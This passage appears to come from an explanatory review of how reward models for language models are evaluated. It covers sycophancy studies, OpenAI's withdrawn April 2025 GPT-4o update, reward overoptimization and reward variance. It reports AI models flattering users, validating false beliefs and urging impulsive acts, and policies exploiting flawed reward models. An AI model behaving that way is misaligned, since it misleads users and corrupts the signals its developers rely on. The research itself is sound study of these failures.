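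Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so the differences are good evidence of the effects of sycophancy. They are weaker evidence of a gap between immediate and informed preferences, because each participant saw only one kind of reply and nobody rated it again after hearing the other person's side of the dispute. The study also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. In some of the real conflicts, the participant may have been right not to apologise.

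In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing all of the user's messages to a romantic partner. Users rated the flagged conversations more favourably than average.

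When a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened, ratings were still above average if users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average if users had acted against their own values. Some of the users in the second group had sent a message written by the chatbot and immediately regretted it. The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the classifier often relied on signs of regret when it counted an action as harmful. But they also fit the idea that people lower their ratings when they notice a problem, and most users who had adopted false beliefs seem not to have noticed one.

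These users chose to leave a rating, and they rated whole conversations without seeing an alternative. So the study can't show that they would have preferred the flagged conversation to a better one. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On 360 artificial prompts, using it to pick the best of up to 32 responses didn't change the share of harmful ones much. Selecting responses this way therefore didn't reproduce the users' apparent preference for harmful responses or counteract it.

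### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the user ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but can favour agreeable responses.

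Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Such tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

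OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

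The case shows that a short test can miss a serious problem even when it records both what users say and what they do. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, and no evidence that the people who liked the update in testing later changed their minds. Those users may have differed from the wider public, or had too few conversations to notice the pattern.

### A study with all three judgments

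None of these studies covers everything needed to judge a reward model. Only Chen and colleagues used votes between two responses, the kind of data reward models usually learn from.

| Study | Immediate judgment | Later choice | Better-informed judgment | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ratings of single tweets | Time on Twitter | None | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Votes between two answers | Follow-up questions | None | Same pool of visitors |
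| Han and colleagues | Reactions to single answers | Use 8 to 14 days later | None | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Ratings of a conversation | Returning an imaginary purchase | Rating after learning the outcome | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Quick verdicts on single answers | None | Untimed readers or program tests | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ratings of one kind of reply | Intentions only | None | Yes |
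| Sharma and colleagues | Ratings of a conversation | Actions mentioned in the conversation | Regret mentioned in the conversation | Yes |

The missing study would collect all three judgments from the same people about the same pairs of responses. Participants would bring tasks that mattered to them, such as a letter for a job they were really applying for. Each task would have three stages:

1. The applicant reads two versions of the letter and marks the better one, following ordinary annotation instructions.
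2. A few days later, the applicant chooses which version to send to the employer.
3. A recruiter in that field checks both versions, and the applicant compares them again after reading the recruiter's comments.

The recruiter has to check both letters because the applicant will never find out how the employer would have answered the unsent one. At the third stage, a random half of the participants should see the letters again without the comments, since people change some answers even when they have learned nothing new. Marking a letter as better might also influence which one the applicant sends, so participants should skip the first stage on some of their tasks.

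Some topics would need a different second stage. For example, researchers couldn't let a parent act on advice to give a dangerous dose of painkiller, so they would have to simulate the choice and report those results separately.

The researchers would then measure the accuracy of a reward model trained on other people's comparisons against the raters' first marks, their later choices and their better-informed judgments. If one reward model scored 76%, 71% and 64%, and another scored 73%, 72% and 70%, the first would do better on ordinary held-out testing but worse on the other two measures. With 1,000 pairs, chance could shift each figure by about three points. A separate result for medical questions would need about 1,000 medical pairs to be as precise.

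The researchers should also report results separately for the pairs on which people changed their minds after reading the specialist's comments. A reward model that matched the informed judgment on 70 of 100 such pairs would have captured something those people missed at first, whereas one that matched their original choice on 70 would be reproducing their mistakes.

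## What happens when a language model is trained against an accurate reward model

A held-out test uses a fixed set of responses, but during training the policy learns to write more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses unlike any in the test. Training can therefore lead the policy to responses that the reward model scores wrongly and that would almost never appear in a sample of ordinary pairs.

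Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a language model's responses has a flaw that makes the reward model score it far too high, and the reward model orders all the other responses correctly. Only 0.2% of random pairs include a flawed response, so accuracy is at least 99.8%. But if a developer generates 1,000 responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, so most of the answers that users see would be flawed.

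*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual course of training against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score almost always goes up, but quality as people would judge it improves only for a while and then often gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimization, and they can measure it by scoring the trained model's responses with a second reward model not used in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two scores as the degree of overoptimization.

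### Choosing the best of several responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. If it orders every pair correctly, the response it scores highest is the best one, regardless of the margin.

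The proof doesn't cover reward models that make mistakes, and each extra candidate is another chance for such a model to make one. When Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to coding problems, many of the models overoptimized, meaning their choices got worse as the number of candidates grew.

Accuracy is a good guide to best-of-N results when the reward models differ widely in quality. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses to each question in seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

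### Why learning depends on the gaps between scores

Policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, do change the policy, by making responses with above-average scores more likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple case in which changing the probability of one response has no side effects on similar ones. Training then pushes each response y up or down by

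$$\text{push on } y = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, r(y) is its score, and r̄ is the policy's current average score. If every response gets the same score, every push is zero. The policy then has no signal about which response is better, as *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes.

Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are for the responses a policy actually tends to write. For two responses y and y′ drawn independently from the policy,

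$$\text{reward variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } \big(r(y) - r(y')\big)^2$$

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows learning however accurate the reward model is. The time the policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times longer. The minimum applies to improvement on the ground truth as well as on the reward model's own score.

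A perfectly accurate reward model can still have very low variance. It could rank every response correctly but give nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to write, with large score gaps only among responses the policy almost never writes. Conversely, a reward model could score one excellent response far above the rest and rank the rest in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%, but the policy could learn the excellent response quickly if it already wrote it occasionally.

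The proof of that contrast assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for every possible response and that training uses exact calculations, whereas real training relies on samples. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly, so the proof doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

Multiplying all the scores by ten raises their variance a hundredfold, but it also amplifies the noise in the estimates used for training. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change their results. Combining several criteria into one score can lower the variance, according to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026). For example, the average of two independent criteria with equal variance has half the variance of either one.

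High reward variance does not guarantee good results either. *MMR1* (2025) proves that for one basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. This improvement is in the reward model's score, so training against a bad reward model with high variance would quickly reinforce the wrong behavior.

### An experiment with a perfectly accurate reward model

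Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and relabelled UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with its judgments. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and "on-policy" responses, which were written by the policy they were about to train. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

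| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

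The perfectly accurate model with a variance of 0.111 improved the policy much more slowly than models with about 65% on-policy accuracy. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on ArmoRM itself could be less effective than training on an imperfect copy with higher variance. In longer runs, the imperfect copies stopped helping sooner, and some could start to make the policy worse.

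After one pass, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With only six reward models, these figures are imprecise, and the negative correlation depends on the model with shrunken gaps. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the other five models identically. Razin and colleagues warn that the relation between accuracy and improvement can change with the choice of reward models. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can improve slowly when trained against an accurate reward model, but it doesn't show how often developers would encounter this.

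The last column shows that a benchmark built from UltraFeedback's responses would have ranked the reward model trained entirely on the policy's responses last, although it was the most accurate of the five on the responses it would score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause overoptimization.

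In another experiment, several language models were trained with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every language model. Training against it produced the largest gains in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, those gains did not carry over to the ground truth.

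### Studies that found accuracy useful

In the most direct test with people, Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to select training pairs for the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained the language model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the language model doesn't write new responses for scoring as it changes. Chatbot Arena users then voted on the resulting models.

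A reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the training results better than any other measure tested, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in each reward model's weaker categories had a higher correlation, 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models, the measure on which the leading reward model had reached 0.93, had almost no correlation with the training results, and RewardBench scores had a negative correlation.

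With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Comparing many measures also tends to make the best one look better than it is. The practical differences were modest too. The most successful of the nine trained models would win about 55% of votes against the original model, and four scored slightly below the original, though these gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

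Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, drew a less favourable conclusion from similar numbers. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each model in turn as the true preference and the other nine as imperfect copies. They measured how much of the possible gain a policy achieved when it was optimised against a copy instead of the original. The correlation between this share and the copy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO, a common policy gradient method.

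Their paper calls this a "weak positive correlation", although 0.75 is almost the same as the figure Frick and colleagues present as a success. The paper warns that reward models of similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. It also reports that the most informative test pairs for PPO compare a very good response with a middling one, while those for best-of-N compare a middling response with a poor one. This makes sense if PPO improves the policy's responses more than best-of-N does, because telling good from very good then matters more. Using more responses per prompt also made accuracy more predictive, even with the same labelling budget.

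Malik and colleagues found that the benefit of higher accuracy levelled off when they used PPO instead of best-of-N. They trained one language model with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. The average started at 54.1, and any decent reward model raised it to about 60, whether that reward model had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on RewardBench 2. The exceptions were reward models built from a different starting model than the language model, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but often failed to improve the language model.

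NVIDIA researchers saw a similar plateau on the original RewardBench in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), where they trained a language model with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but higher scores did not always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a helpfulness test judged by a language model. The researchers suspect that gains above about 90 on RewardBench matter less than whether the language model being trained can exploit the reward model. The smallest reward model tended to reward longer answers, while the largest kept response lengths much more stable.

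### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing a response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether those reasons were sound. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, while the other is cold. A reward model that picks the first because of its bullet points has chosen the better reply, but a policy trained on its judgments may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

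Two reward models had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), but the first gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct choices and the second for 59%. A policy trained with the first model kept improving, while one trained with the second collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

Across the reward models tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the later test results of the language models trained against them. A "fidelity score", which counts a choice only if both the label and the reasons are right, correlated at 0.95. The pattern was the same on the two other benchmarks.

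The result is promising, but it rests on only a few reward models, some of which the team had trained specifically to give better reasons. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so the fidelity score may partly measure similarity to one strong model. The fidelity score also can't be used on ordinary reward models, because they give no reasons.

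*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the general idea. When the researchers stopped rewarding agreement on individual criteria, the reward model kept getting better at the final choice, but its judgments on those criteria got much worse.

### Errors that help training

Shang and colleagues show that some errors that lower accuracy do no harm in training and a few even help. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and that their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average is −0.62, so the formula above gives these initial pushes:

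- excellent response: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016
- mediocre response: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284

The mediocre response gains about 18 times as fast as the excellent one because the policy already writes it more often, and the policy can get stuck on it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the reward model's accuracy falls but training improves. The average reward drops to −0.98, the push on the excellent response becomes 0.020, and the push on the mediocre one becomes slightly negative, so the policy moves toward the excellent response.

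Other errors make little difference. If the reward model wrongly scores a response below the policy's average, that response usually won't become more common, so the error matters only if the response was one of the best. Errors on very rare responses also have a negligible effect over a fixed length of training, but the longer the training, the rarer the responses must be for this to hold. The flawed responses that best-of-1,000 sampling easily finds might therefore do no damage in a short training run.

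Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ordering if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were still below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to generate didn't consistently help.

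### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. "Test scores" are results on sets of questions, some graded against fixed answers and some by a language model.

| Study | Reward models | Method | Measure of success | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Five trained, one altered | Policy gradient | ArmoRM's scores | −0.28 (on-policy) |
| Frick and colleagues | Nine public | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
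| Wen, Lou and colleagues | Ten with flipped labels | Best-of-N and PPO | Another of the ten | 0.75 and 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 and 17 | Best-of-N and PPO | Test scores | 0.87, then a plateau |
| Lai and colleagues | A handful that give reasons | Reinforcement learning | Test scores | 0.37 (HelpSteer3) |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 public | Policy gradient | ArmoRM's scores | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

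One reason for the disagreement is the range of reward models in each study. A correlation shrinks when the candidates are nearly alike, even if the underlying relation is the same. If accuracy varies only u times as much in a narrow group as in a wide one, a correlation of r in the wide group becomes

$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

assuming a straight-line relation with even scatter. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, the result is 0.32. Accuracy in the R-Align comparison ran only from about 73% to 76% on HelpSteer3, so a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a strong relation over a wider range. Fidelity scores were much more spread out, which probably helped them predict the results. Range can't be the whole explanation, however, because Shang and colleagues chose reward models with widely varying benchmark scores and still found weak correlations.

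How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the training method. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a study, where other differences are smaller. Both Wen, Lou and colleagues and Malik and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results. This fits the theory, since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while policy gradient training also depends on the gaps between them and on what the policy already tends to write. Frick and colleagues used reward model scores only to choose pairs for DPO, so the size of the gaps had no direct effect there either. They caution that online methods such as PPO may need different things from a reward model.

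The evidence is mixed on whether the source of the test pairs matters. Razin and colleagues found a large difference between accuracy on the policy's responses and accuracy on a dataset's responses, but Wen, Lou and colleagues found that testing on the policy's responses didn't consistently improve predictions. This may be because the first team trained reward models on different sources of responses, while the second varied only how many labels were wrong, which would probably affect accuracy on all sources alike.

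### When another reward model stands in for people

Several of these experiments used a reward model's scores, rather than human judgments, as the true preferences. A reward model can score any number of responses at every stage of training, which would be far too expensive with human judges. Researchers often choose one much larger than the models being tested, so that its preferences, like those of humans, are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

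This design suits the study of optimization. If a policy improves slowly when trained against a perfectly accurate copy of ArmoRM, the cause can't be that the copy ranks responses differently from ArmoRM. But "perfectly accurate" here means that the copy always agrees with ArmoRM, which matched only 74.3% of the choices in RewardBench's older human preference sets. A copy with the same rankings would match the same share. If ArmoRM overvalues some feature of style, a policy that learns to produce that feature counts as improved in this experiment.

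Both Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a different reward model as the ground truth and found similar patterns, so the results don't depend on using ArmoRM. The experiments still measure only how well a policy trained with one reward model scores under another.

Frick and colleagues asked people to vote, so their correlation of 0.77 is the most relevant figure here for human preferences. But the voters reacted immediately to two responses, and PPE measures accuracy with the same kind of judgment. If a policy won votes through flattery, the experiment would have counted that as a success for the reward model used to train it. Flattery also seems to have helped the GPT-4o update do well in testing before OpenAI withdrew it.
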